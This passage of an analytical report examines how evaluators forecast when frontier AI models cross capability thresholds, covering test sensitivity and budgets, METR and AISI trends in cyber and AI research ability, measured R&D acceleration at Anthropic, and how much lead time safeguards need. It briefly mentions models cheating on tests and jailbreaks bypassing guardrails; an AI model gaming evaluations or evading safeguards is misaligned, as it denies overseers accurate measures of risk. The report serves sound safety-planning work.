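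The results get much worse when testing becomes sparse beyond the threshold. When the detection rate drops to 0.1 above level 6, the evaluator with less sensitive tests has a 40% chance of missing the crossing. If the threshold itself lies above the point where testing drops off, the chance exceeds 80% for both evaluators. A developer therefore needs good tests for abilities somewhat beyond the threshold as well as at it. The numbers are illustrative, and they rest on a strong assumption that there are no false alarms, since a model that cheats can pass a test without having the ability.

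*On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation* (Bova, 2025) adds evaluation costs and a limited budget. It simulates a new model every three months from 2025 to 2030, with horizons doubling every seven months, as in METR's original data. The threshold is a horizon of about twelve days. In the same data, a task that takes a person twice as long costs about twice as much to run. A full evaluation includes tasks of every length from those the model passes 90% of the time to those it passes 10% of the time. If the budget can't cover them all, the evaluator drops the hardest tasks first.

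Because costs double each time task length doubles, most of the budget goes to the hardest tasks. Halving the budget removes roughly the top doubling of difficulty, and cutting it to a tenth removes a little over three doublings. Bova compared two ways of using the remaining tasks: a weighted score, which sums the success rates with more weight on harder tasks, and the 50% horizon, read from a fitted curve of the type METR uses.

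The weighted score worked well only with close to the full budget. With smaller budgets, the simulated evaluator detected the crossing late, and as the budget shrank it more often failed to detect it at all before 2030. The pass mark was about 62.5, the score of a model exactly at the threshold on the full set of tasks. If a budget cut removes tasks that would have earned that model 10 points, it scores about 52.5 and has to make up the difference on easier tasks, most of which it already passes.

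The fitted curve showed no such delay, because a missing task does not count against the model. The success rates on the remaining tasks are enough to fit the curve and find where success falls to 50%. If success falls by ten points per doubling, the hardest tasks in a full evaluation are about five and a half doublings above the horizon. Even a tenfold budget cut would leave some tasks above the horizon, so the evaluator would not have to extrapolate.

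Bova tested the fitted curve under easier conditions than an evaluator would have in practice. His simulated models follow exactly the kind of curve the estimator fits, all with the same steepness, and the evaluator knows every task's difficulty. METR's success with a single steepness supports the shared steepness, but careless failures on easy tasks and Fithian's flat stretch do not fit the assumed curve. An evaluator could also reduce the delay under the weighted score by recalculating the pass mark whenever it drops tasks. The result still supports recording each task's difficulty, which lets evaluators compare a cheap test with an expensive one.

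### What more spending can remove

Adding tasks makes the dating more precise. When METR enlarged its suite, the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 shrank from 3.5 doublings to 2.1, or from about 14 months to 8.4 if the doubling time is four months. However, most of the new long tasks had estimated lengths, and METR's intervals don't account for errors in those estimates. ErnestScribbler found that including the uncertainty in human times widens the intervals by 14%.

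Timing more people would reduce this uncertainty, but the work required grows as models become able to do longer tasks. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, so timing three people on each of 50 month-long tasks would take about 25,000 hours, or twelve and a half years of one person's work. Even if everyone worked at the same time, the timing would take at least a month, in which the best horizon could grow by a quarter of a doubling. Thresholds that require high reliability are even harder to date. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would need about 300 very different tasks in each band of task lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty.

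METR released longer tasks in November 2026, along with new measurements. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports those measurements and concludes that the capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes more open-ended work. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. More money can pay for both coding tasks and tasks that call for judgement, but someone still has to decide how much each kind should count towards a threshold for automating AI research.

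Results from everyday work may also differ from those on a test. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a November 2026 update, estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours and 35% of those lasting four to eight. Extending that decline to shorter tasks puts the length at which agents succeed half the time at a little over two hours. This is more than two doublings, or about nine months of progress, below even the 11.3 hours that METR measured for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both figures could be right, since the tasks and the definition of success differ, but they would give very different crossing dates.

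Some of the uncertainty would remain even if everyone agreed on the tasks and the scoring. In the invented example, suppose the developer waits for 95% confidence that a model is above the threshold. With a standard error of 0.7 doublings, the measured horizon must be about 1.15 doublings past the threshold, which typically happens 4.6 months after the real crossing. If the developer instead acts as soon as it can't rule out a crossing with 95% confidence, it typically acts 4.6 months before the real crossing. Better tests would bring these dates closer together. The developer could also use them to re-test old models and date a past crossing more precisely, but only to the period between the last model below the threshold and the first one above it.

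## Whether trends gave warning of the cyber and AI research advances of 2026

Two advances in 2026 surprised many forecasters. Models began to complete long simulated cyberattacks, and OpenAI moved its cyber rating from High to Critical within seven months. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research. A forecaster could have missed these advances by overlooking a trend, by misjudging inputs such as spending, or by relying on tests that could not measure the newest models. These errors may not explain all of the surprise.

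### Cyber trends up to the spring

AISI's estimate of the doubling time for cyber tasks had fallen from eight months to 4.7 by February 2026. The newer figure described progress since late 2024, when developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Three doublings take two years at the older rate and 14 months at the newer one.

AISI did not publish the February estimate until May, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, but outsiders could have come close to it by assuming that cyber capability would follow the trend in software tasks. AISI calculates that METR's results for those tasks imply a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024.

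By May, two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had substantially exceeded both cyber trends. The February trend had looked solid because leaving out any single model still gave a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This showed that no single model determined the fit, but not whether the next model would follow the trend.

By a rough calculation, Mythos Preview far exceeded both trends. AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in late September 2025, would succeed 80% of the time on cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. Six months later, the slower trend would have raised that to 27 minutes and the faster one to 39. Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's tasks estimated to take eight hours or more, on every attempt. An 80% horizon of eight hours would be almost five doublings above 16 minutes.

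This comparison probably exaggerates the jump, because Sonnet 4.5 may not have been the best cyber model of its time. Six tasks are also a very small sample. A model that could do only 61% of such tasks would still complete all six about one time in twenty. The longest task was 12 hours, so AISI couldn't tell how quickly the new models' reliability would fall on longer ones. When AISI removed its limit of 2.5 million tokens, success rates were too high for it to calculate a time horizon. AISI could establish that the models had beaten the trend, but not by how much, and it left open whether they belonged to a new, faster trend.

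### From simulated attacks to a Critical rating

AISI also tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of small companies with no active defences. The attacker starts with access to the network. One range, "The Last Ones", takes 32 steps to complete. GPT-5.5 completed it in three of ten attempts, and a newer version of Mythos Preview in six. The newer Mythos was also the first model to complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", which it did in three of ten attempts. This result came from an update to an existing model, so a forecaster who counted only new releases would have missed it.

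Under the assumptions of the earlier 50-step example, a model that improves from 96.3% to 98.4% reliability on each step would complete this range 60% of the time instead of 30%. AISI also records the average number of steps a model completes, which shows improvement earlier than the count of completed attacks. Ten attempts are too few to show that Mythos was better than GPT-5.5 at this range.

OpenAI first treated a model as High for cybersecurity in February 2026, as a precaution, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. It designated Astra as Critical on 1 September.

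Seven months is about one and a half doublings at AISI's faster rate and less than one at its slower rate. A forecaster in February who judged the Critical level to be three doublings above the High level would have predicted the crossing in April 2027, 14 months later, at the faster rate and in early 2028 at the slower rate. Either the models improved faster than the trend, the Critical level was closer than three doublings, or both. Nobody can tell how much each contributed, because OpenAI does not define its levels by task length.

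The adjustments from earlier sections would have helped this forecaster. An elicitation margin of one doubling shortens the wait from 14 months to 9.4, and multiplying by 0.75, the invented developer's correction for past errors, shortens it to about seven. The exact match with September is luck, since the three doublings, the margin and the correction are all assumptions. Still, ordinary corrections could have covered a surprise of this size without anyone foreseeing Mythos.

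Forecasters could not use AISI's results to date the Critical crossing, because AISI's ranges were undefended and OpenAI's threshold concerns well-defended systems. They still showed the public that the cyber trend had broken, about three months before OpenAI announced its concern about Astra in August. Using the 4.7-month trend was reasonable given the evidence in February, but a forecaster still using it in July was making a correctable error.

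### How METR measured progress at Anthropic

The main evidence on AI research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and took no payment, though Anthropic let them use its models for free.

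thezvi, a newsletter by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, reprints METR's main findings and a summary of the data it saw. METR had benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and the efficiency of training methods, staff numbers, and spending on running AI agents. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. It would not have been surprised by a true figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

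The central measurement is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports METR's finding that the score rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and 29 points a year afterwards. The later rate is 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

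Ramez Naam's rule of thumb in *The Real World vs the Graphs* is that five points on Epoch's index correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. If the rule also holds for Anthropic's version, the doubling time fell from four months to 2.1 months. The developer in the invented example would then expect to cross the threshold after about six months instead of twelve, three months before its safeguards are ready. If progress sped up by a factor of only 1.3, it would expect to cross after 9.2 months, just after the safeguards are ready. With a factor of 3, it would expect to cross after four months.

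The result depends on how METR analysed the data. Other reasonable choices gave accelerations from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports METR's suggestion that the lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. Naam adds that much of the acceleration visible in public data came from Anthropic catching up with other companies. Catching up does not bring a crossing date forward until the company takes the lead.

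Readers cannot check much of this, because Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that evidence had been removed and say which conclusions depended on it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and would help other companies speed up too.

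OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026), as quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that meets its High threshold for AI self-improvement. The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol does not meet it, though both models are Critical for cybersecurity. The 2025 text of OpenAI's framework defines High as an effect equal to giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. This definition concerns help for researchers, so meeting the threshold does not confirm that OpenAI's progress has also doubled in speed.

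### When the acceleration became visible

A change in the slope of a trend is hard to see at first. By Naam's rule, the extra 14 points a year at Anthropic equal 2.8 doublings. After three months, the models would have been only 0.7 doublings above the old trend, which is about the measurement error for a single model's time horizon. After a year, the gap would have been four times as large. AECI combines many tests and may be less noisy than a time horizon, but even Anthropic would have struggled to recognise the change by January 2026.

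Outsiders had to wait longer because they could not see the newest models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR's findings drew on three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. According to thezvi, adding recent internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 times, the figure in an earlier Anthropic system card, to 1.9 times. Without data from the internal models, one could still argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate.

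Anthropic also gave the public a lower estimate than its private evidence supported. In the public version of an August report, it wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. In the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate was just below two times the speed. It thought the true figure was more likely lower than higher, but that a figure above two was plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 times from one of the indicators in the private version. It judged that the public report understated the acceleration overall, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

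It is uncertain when Anthropic's models crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, but Anthropic did not declare its threshold for AI research met until 10 November. A forecaster who predicted July might have been right, yet scoring against the November date would make the forecast almost four months too early.

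### What forecasters had expected

Some people had warned that AI could speed up research considerably before it could do all of the work. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for overlooking this possibility. But few expected the effect to be large so soon. Before Epoch AI had scored Mythos, Todd judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress greatly. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

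Anyone who relied on published trends could have confused two accelerations. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of capability and compared how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributed to reasoning models. But METR's comparison period begins in March 2024, so it already includes most of the progress from reasoning models, and the doubling at Anthropic was in addition to that progress.

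The AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates later around the turn of the year, then brought them forward in April, August and November. Its main milestone is now the Superhuman AI Researcher, roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, whose forecasts were the group's earliest, gave a 50% chance of reaching it before 2029. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected it in 2027, provided that developers do not deliberately slow down. thezvi quotes Eli Lifland as saying that his median had moved from about 2030.

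Three of the four revisions brought the dates forward, but that is weak evidence of bias. If each revision were equally likely to go either way, at least three of four would go in the same direction 62% of the time.

The size of the last revision is more informative. Lifland and colleagues estimate that METR's findings imply a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI alone. Even the most aggressive of their August forecasts gave less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. METR measured a 1.9-fold acceleration and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the increase, and adding 80% of 0.9 to 1 also gives about 1.7. If the true acceleration were 1.3-fold, at the low end of what METR thought plausible, the same calculation would give 1.24. That is close to the 1.2 that Lifland and colleagues use in one of their scenarios for May, and would not have been much of a surprise. How badly the August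 forecasts failed therefore depends partly on evidence that is not public.

The new dates also vary with the method. When Lifland and colleagues kept only the runs of their model that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up, the median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. A straight-line projection of research taste, the skill of choosing which ideas to pursue, gave July or September 2027. A projection of staff-reported productivity gains gave mid-2028. The dates span about sixteen months, partly because small differences in feedback from AI research have large effects on later progress. thezvi thinks a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 is less likely than not, and worries that some people are overreacting to METR's report.

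### Did AI or spending cause it?

METR estimated that AI caused most of the acceleration by October 2026, "perhaps" 80%, but stressed that this was a guess. It thought other causes had probably played a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration began. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model said in informal polls and interviews that they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Progress could still have only doubled, because research also needs compute for experiments, which AI assistance does not supply. But the staff's answers are weak evidence of how much AI contributed. In its May review, METR had criticised Anthropic's use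 of a similar survey, partly because earlier research had found it hard to get accurate answers to such questions.

The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano offer a different explanation. According to Naam's summary of their analysis, faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, and how much AI contributed remains an open question. This can be true even if METR is right about training compute, because a company can also spend more on experiments, data and staff. Under Whitfill and colleagues' rule, described earlier, faster growth in compute for experiments would speed up progress in training methods even without help from AI.

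The two explanations also overlap. When Anthropic pays to run thousands of AI agents on research tasks, an economist may count the cost as spending, while METR may count the result as a contribution from AI. Someone could then attribute 60% of the acceleration to spending and 80% to AI without making a mistake, because part of the acceleration is counted under both.

The difference matters most to forecasters when conditions change. If a temporary rise in spending on experiments caused the acceleration, progress should slow when budgets stop growing so fast. If AI caused it, better models may speed up progress further, at least until something else limits it. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress over the next twelve months, but it had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times during the investigation and was not confident in its final view.

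### Results on real research tasks

Naam objects more broadly that benchmark trends badly overstate both what AI can do and how quickly it is improving at real work. He uses data from OpenAI and Google on tasks their staff gave to AI. Models could complete tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with 80% success. Estimates of the 80% time horizon based on the Epoch Capabilities Index were 41 times as long as Google's figure and 33 times as long as OpenAI's.

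METR had expected some of this gap, because it bases task lengths on the time a generally skilled programmer takes, and a specialist may work up to ten times as fast. But the gap is 33-fold, which equals five doublings, or twenty months at a four-month doubling time. If a threshold required an AI system to do real research reliably, a forecaster who took today's ability from a benchmark could predict the crossing almost two years too early.

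An 80% success rate is a demanding standard for messy work. If 15% of tasks are impossible as written, a model must complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to 16 minutes to allow for unclear tasks and faulty tools, and says the remaining uncertainty doesn't change any of his conclusions much.

A constant gap would affect only the level of the trend, but Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than benchmark trends would predict. If he is right, the benchmark doubling time is too short for forecasts about real work. But his evidence for this covers only four months at one company. Success at a given task length can also stay flat while the models get better, if OpenAI's researchers give them harder tasks as they improve.

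METR's estimate for Anthropic covers well-specified tasks, whereas Naam's data come from everyday work with unclear instructions, so both could be right. But Naam's findings weaken the case for extending the acceleration METR measured to the complete automation of research, which would require AI to do poorly specified work too.

### Sorting the errors

The table sorts the surprises by cause, using the evidence available by late November 2026.

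| Surprise | Visible in earlier trends | Explained by inputs | Due to measurement | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's cyber doubling time fell from 8 to 4.7 months | Mostly, since software horizons were doubling about as fast | Unknown | Small changes when AISI leaves out single models | Little |
| Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 beat the 4.7-month trend | Only the direction | Unknown without figures for training compute | Too few long tasks to measure the jump | Most of it |
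| OpenAI's rating went from High to Critical in seven months | Partly, from May | Unknown | Neither level is defined by task length, and the first rating was a precaution | How far apart the levels were |
| Progress at Anthropic nearly doubled | To Anthropic by August, to others mostly from September | Disputed | Estimates run from 1.1 to 2.9 times | How much AI contributed |

September appears in the last row because Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published that month, estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. thezvi argues that people who changed their forecasts sharply in November had failed to take such statements seriously. That criticism is fair for anyone who had expected 1.2 times and did not revise after the system card appeared, but less fair for forecasts made in the spring, when the slope had changed only months earlier and the internal models that confirmed the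 change did not yet exist.

The second row is the strongest evidence for irreducible error. In February 2026, a forecaster with AISI's data, a sound method and no bias would still have expected much weaker cyber models than Mythos Preview. People inside Anthropic may have had more accurate expectations, since they could watch the model in training. A wider prediction interval could have allowed for such a jump, but nothing in AISI's published data suggested that a jump would come that spring.

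### Data that would settle the disputes

To compare spending and AI as explanations, analysts need monthly figures since early 2024 for training compute, experimental compute, the cost of running AI agents and the number of research staff. Companies could publish these as an index, with January 2024 set to 100, to show growth rates without revealing how much they spend.

Scores for every internal model on a fixed set of tests, with the date each model finished training, would show when the acceleration began. OpenAI has taken a step in this direction. thezvi reports in *AI #196* that the company published how its models' pre-training perplexity has improved over time and urged other companies to do the same. Perplexity is another way of expressing pre-training loss, so it tracks progress without depending on any one benchmark. Like loss, it is a weak guide to particular abilities, and it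 does not cover later training, such as reinforcement learning.

Naam's claim needs a different test. A company could run each new model on a fixed sample of past research tasks and have the same people grade the results without knowing which model did the work. If success rose quickly on the fixed tasks but stayed flat in everyday use, researchers were probably giving AI harder work. If it rose slowly in both, Naam would be right about the pace. The test would work only if newer models had not seen the old solutions in training.

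Researchers may never be able to determine AI's share of the acceleration from existing records, because the teams that use AI most may also have the most compute and the best staff. Anthropic could randomly assign some projects to use an older model for a few weeks and compare their progress with that of the other projects. This would measure only short-term effects, and people who rely on the newest model may work unusually slowly without it.

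OpenAI could publish dated results on the same cyber tests for every model from GPT-5.3-Codex to Astra. Analysts could then see whether ability rose steadily between the two ratings or jumped with one model. Longer tasks would show how far above the trend Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 really were. AISI is already building harder ranges with active defences.

Anthropic has promised its own report on the pace of its progress and how that pace compares with its safety policy. McCandlish's objection to sharing what drives the speed-up would apply to a detailed breakdown of compute, even as an index, but less to year-old figures. If Anthropic will not publish current figures, it could give a second outside team the same access as METR and let that team make its own estimate before seeing METR's.

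## How much lead time safeguards need when the date is uncertain

With an elicitation margin of one doubling, the developer in the invented example expects to cross the capability threshold in eight months. It needs nine months of lead time to build and check its safeguards, so by that forecast it is already a month late in starting. Because the forecast is uncertain, the developer has to decide what chance of being late it will tolerate and set its start date accordingly.

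### From a range of dates to a start date

This example assumes a median wait of eight months, so the crossing is equally likely to come before or after that. It also assumes that the wait is log-normal, meaning that its logarithm is normally distributed, with a standard deviation σ of 0.5. A log-normal wait can't be negative, and its errors are measured as ratios, as in the correction for past errors. The developer could estimate σ from the spread of those past errors. With a σ of 0.5, about two thirds of outcomes fall within a factor of 1.65 of the median, or between 4.9 and 13.2 months. If the developer starts work on the safeguards today, there is a 59% chance that the crossing comes before they are ready.

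To lower that chance, the developer chooses the largest chance of being late it will accept and finds the date by which the crossing has exactly that chance of having happened. Statisticians call this date a quantile. Subtracting the lead time gives

start date = m × exp(−z × σ) − L,

where m is the median wait, L is the lead time, and z depends on the tolerated chance. It is 1.28 for 10%, 1.64 for 5% and 2.33 for 1%. For a tolerated chance of 10%, the safeguards must be ready in 8 × exp(−0.64) = 4.2 months, so a nine-month build should have begun 4.8 months ago.

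| Tolerated chance of being late | Ready in (σ = 0.5) | Should have begun | Ready in (σ = 0.8) | Should have begun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 months | 1 month ago | 8 months | 1 month ago |
| 20% | 5.3 months | 3.7 months ago | 4.1 months | 4.9 months ago |
| 10% | 4.2 months | 4.8 months ago | 2.9 months | 6.1 months ago |
| 5% | 3.5 months | 5.5 months ago | 2.1 months | 6.9 months ago |
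| 1% | 2.5 months | 6.5 months ago | 1.2 months | 7.8 months ago |

The safety buffer is the gap between the median crossing and the date the safeguards must be ready, here 8 − 4.2 = 3.8 months. The developer can also express the buffer as a factor, exp(z × σ), and divide the median wait by it to get the deadline. For a 10% chance of being late, the factor is about 1.9 when σ is 0.5 and 2.8 when σ is 0.8.

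The factor is more useful for planning ahead. A developer with a nine-month build should start when the median wait has fallen to 9 × 1.9, or about 17 months. At four months per doubling, its best model is then more than four doublings below the threshold and may look harmless. This start date is earlier than the one in the table, which relies on today's forecast, because a developer planning 4.8 months ago would have faced a longer wait and, with the same σ, more uncertainty in months.

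A developer that has missed its start date can build a simpler safeguard in less time or delay the model. In the invented example, it would have to delay the crossing by 4.8 months to reduce the chance of being late to 10%. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Anthropic announced on 30 November 2026 that it had moved the initial training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment first. It will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. In the invented example, a six-week delay would reduce the chance of being late only from 59% to 46%.

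### Choosing the tolerated chance

The tolerated chance should depend on how much worse it is to be late than early. Suppose each month in which finished safeguards wait for the crossing costs C_early, and each month in which a dangerous model lacks them costs C_late. If the developer plans to finish slightly later, it saves some of C_early when the crossing has not yet happened and pays more of C_late when it has. At the best finish date, the expected saving equals the expected extra cost. If p is the chance that the crossing comes first, then

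C_late × p = C_early × (1 − p), so p = C_early ÷ (C_early + C_late).

If having safeguards late is 19 times as bad as having them early, the developer should tolerate a 1 in 20, or 5%, chance that they are late. A ratio of 9 gives 10%, and a ratio of 99 gives 1%.

Nobody can measure the harm from a month without safeguards precisely, but a rough estimate is often enough. With σ at 0.5, raising the ratio from 9 to 19 moves the start date by only three weeks, and raising it from 19 to 99 moves it by another month. An error in σ can matter more. At a 10% tolerance, raising σ from 0.5 to 0.8 moves the start date by about six weeks.

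In the formula, harm grows steadily with time. But if someone steals a model, the developer can't get it back, so one day without protection may do as much damage as a month. If being late by any amount is as bad as being 19 months early, the best finish date is 3.3 months away instead of 3.5, and the chance of being late is just under 4%.

The answer also depends on whose losses the developer counts. The developer pays for an early start, but the public would suffer most of the harm from a late one. A developer that counted only a tenth of the harm would use a ratio of 1.9 instead of 19, so it would tolerate a 34% chance of being late and plan to finish in 6.6 months instead of 3.5.

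Developers have said little about how much risk they accept. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' safety policies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Readers of the scored versions could not have worked out whether a company's buffer matched its tolerance for risk, though some policies have changed since.

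### When the lead time is uncertain too

The build time has so far been fixed at nine months, but real safeguards have few precedents for estimating it. Anthropic published its plans for the ASL-3 safeguards, which are stronger protections against misuse and theft, in October 2024 (Anthropic 2026). Its teams were already building some of them, and it first released a model under these protections in May 2025, so the work took at least seven months.

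A more recent project finished sooner than planned. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a goal, set on 19 February 2026, to develop an internal method of finding jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past a model's safeguards. The method had to do at least as well as all the outsiders who had taken part in Anthropic's reward programme for finding jailbreaks. Anthropic aimed to finish by 1 January 2027 but finished on 6 October 2026, after 7.5 months instead of 10.4. It had warned that this was a research problem and that progress might be hard to predict. However, the document is an archive to which Anthropic moves goals only when it completes or substantially changes them, so the archive alone would make its projects look faster than they are.

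Suppose the lead time in the invented example is also log-normal, with a median of nine months and a σ of 0.3. About two thirds of such builds take between 6.7 and 12.1 months. If the lead time and the crossing date are independent, the developer should have started 6.6 months ago, rather than 4.8, to keep the chance of being late at 10%.

Planning for both slow work on the safeguards and an early crossing of the capability threshold overstates the lead time needed to keep the chance of being late at 10%, because the two are unlikely to happen together. The safeguards have a 10% chance of taking longer than 13.2 months to build, and the threshold has a 10% chance of being crossed within 4.2 months. Subtracting the second figure from the first puts the start date nine months ago, which would leave less than a 4% chance of being late.

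The date a dangerous capability arrives and the time needed to build safeguards may not be independent. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* describes a stock market filing in which Anthropic warned that AI could accelerate model development beyond the company's ability to build, test and introduce safeguards. Anthropic also admitted that it had not always noticed past accelerations promptly. Each month of delay in noticing leaves one month less to build safeguards. But AI can also speed up work on safeguards. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that Claude is helping Anthropic replace outside software with more secure software of its own. If faster AI progress also shortens the time needed to build safeguards, the developer needs a smaller buffer than it would if the two were independent.

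Some lead times are little more than guesses. For the threshold on automating AI research, Anthropic's 2026 policy includes "moonshot" projects to find unprecedented ways of protecting its models from the world's best-resourced attackers. No project of this kind has been completed, so there is no example from which to estimate how long one takes. Waiting for outside review before relying on a safeguard could add a month to a developer's lead time, since Anthropic asks outside reviewers to comment on its risk reports within 30 days.

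### What engineers' safety factors rely on

Structural engineers face a similar problem, because they don't know exactly how strong a beam is or how much weight it will have to carry. A safety factor is the strength divided by the expected load. A hook that breaks at five tonnes and is rated for one has a safety factor of five. The reliability index also takes account of how uncertain the strength and the load are. If both are log-normal and independent, it is

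ln(median strength ÷ median load) ÷ √(σ² of strength + σ² of load).

The index is the number of standard deviations between the typical case and failure. For safeguards, the wait until the crossing replaces strength, and the lead time replaces load. If the developer in the invented example starts today, the index is ln(8 ÷ 9) ÷ √(0.25 + 0.09), or about −0.2, which means a 58% chance that the safeguards will be late.

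European building standards typically aim for a reliability index of 3.8 over fifty years, or a failure probability of about 7 in 100,000. To match that, the developer would have to start its nine-month build when the median forecast date for the crossing was almost seven years away. A forecast that far ahead would probably have a larger σ, so even seven years might not be enough.

Engineers can aim for such small probabilities because they have data. They test samples of concrete and steel until they break, then usually design for a strength that about 95% of samples exceed, which is a quantile rule. They also have decades of wind and snow records, and the performance of existing buildings shows whether the factors are adequate. Aviation regulators likewise use past data and well-understood causes of failure to set limits on catastrophic failures per flight hour. *Thresholds for Frontier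 AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, argues that such limits are much harder to set for frontier AI, which lacks historical data and may fail in unprecedented ways.

Developers have declared too few threshold crossings to check a small probability that safeguards will be late. Showing with 95% confidence that this probability is below 10% would take 29 independent cases with no late safeguards, and showing that it is below 1% would take about 300.

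Extreme cases are a further problem because distributions that are similar for ordinary outcomes can differ for rare ones. In the invented example, an analyst could replace the normal curve for the logarithm of the wait with a heavier-tailed one (Student's t with three degrees of freedom), scaled so that the chance of a crossing within 4.2 months is still 10%. The period with a 1% chance of a crossing then shrinks from 2.5 months to 1.4, and the period with a 0.1% chance shrinks from more than seven weeks to less than five days. A planner can therefore put more trust in a buffer designed for a 10% chance that safeguards are late than in one designed for a 0.1% chance.

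Unlike wind or snow, attackers look for the weakest point and change their methods when a defence works. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, judged that people could bypass virtually all guardrails of the time through jailbreaks or further training. They recommend setting some thresholds as if the model had no guardrails, and including a margin of safety in thresholds generally. They suggest a threshold about halfway to human expert ability for models whose weights (the numbers that make up the model) the developer will publish, because the developer can't withdraw such a model later.

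Raman and colleagues also describe two ways to compare a measured uplift with a threshold. A developer can check whether the average is below the threshold, or whether the upper end of the confidence interval is. In the wet-lab trial described earlier, language models raised success on a typical task by an estimated factor of about 1.4, with a 95% range reaching 2.62. If the threshold were a doubling of the success rate, the models would pass the first check and fail the second. Raman and colleagues recommend a larger study when the interval overlaps the threshold in this way. The buffer needed for uncertainty shrinks as the data improve, much as engineers can justify a smaller safety factor for a material they have tested thoroughly.

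### Anthropic's buffers in compute and months

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, included a sixfold buffer in effective compute. A year later, Anthropic acknowledged that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish this buffer, because it could not confidently predict one with its methods. It relied on observations and rough predictions instead. It considered the risk minimal as long as abilities improved smoothly with scale, but said it might later need quantitative predictions.

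In October 2024, Anthropic dropped the sixfold requirement and said it would run full tests after either a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of improvements in how people trained and used existing models. The previous interval was three months, which Anthropic said had led its teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing.

How long a compute buffer lasts depends on the pace of progress. In an example from Anthropic's 2026 policy, effective compute normally grows ninefold a year. At that rate, a sixfold buffer lasts 9.8 months, just enough for a nine-month build if nothing goes wrong. If progress doubles in speed, effective compute grows 81-fold a year and the same buffer lasts 4.9 months. This is a practical concern because METR estimated that the pace of Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled by October 2026. A company that states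 its buffer in compute has to recalculate it whenever the pace changes.

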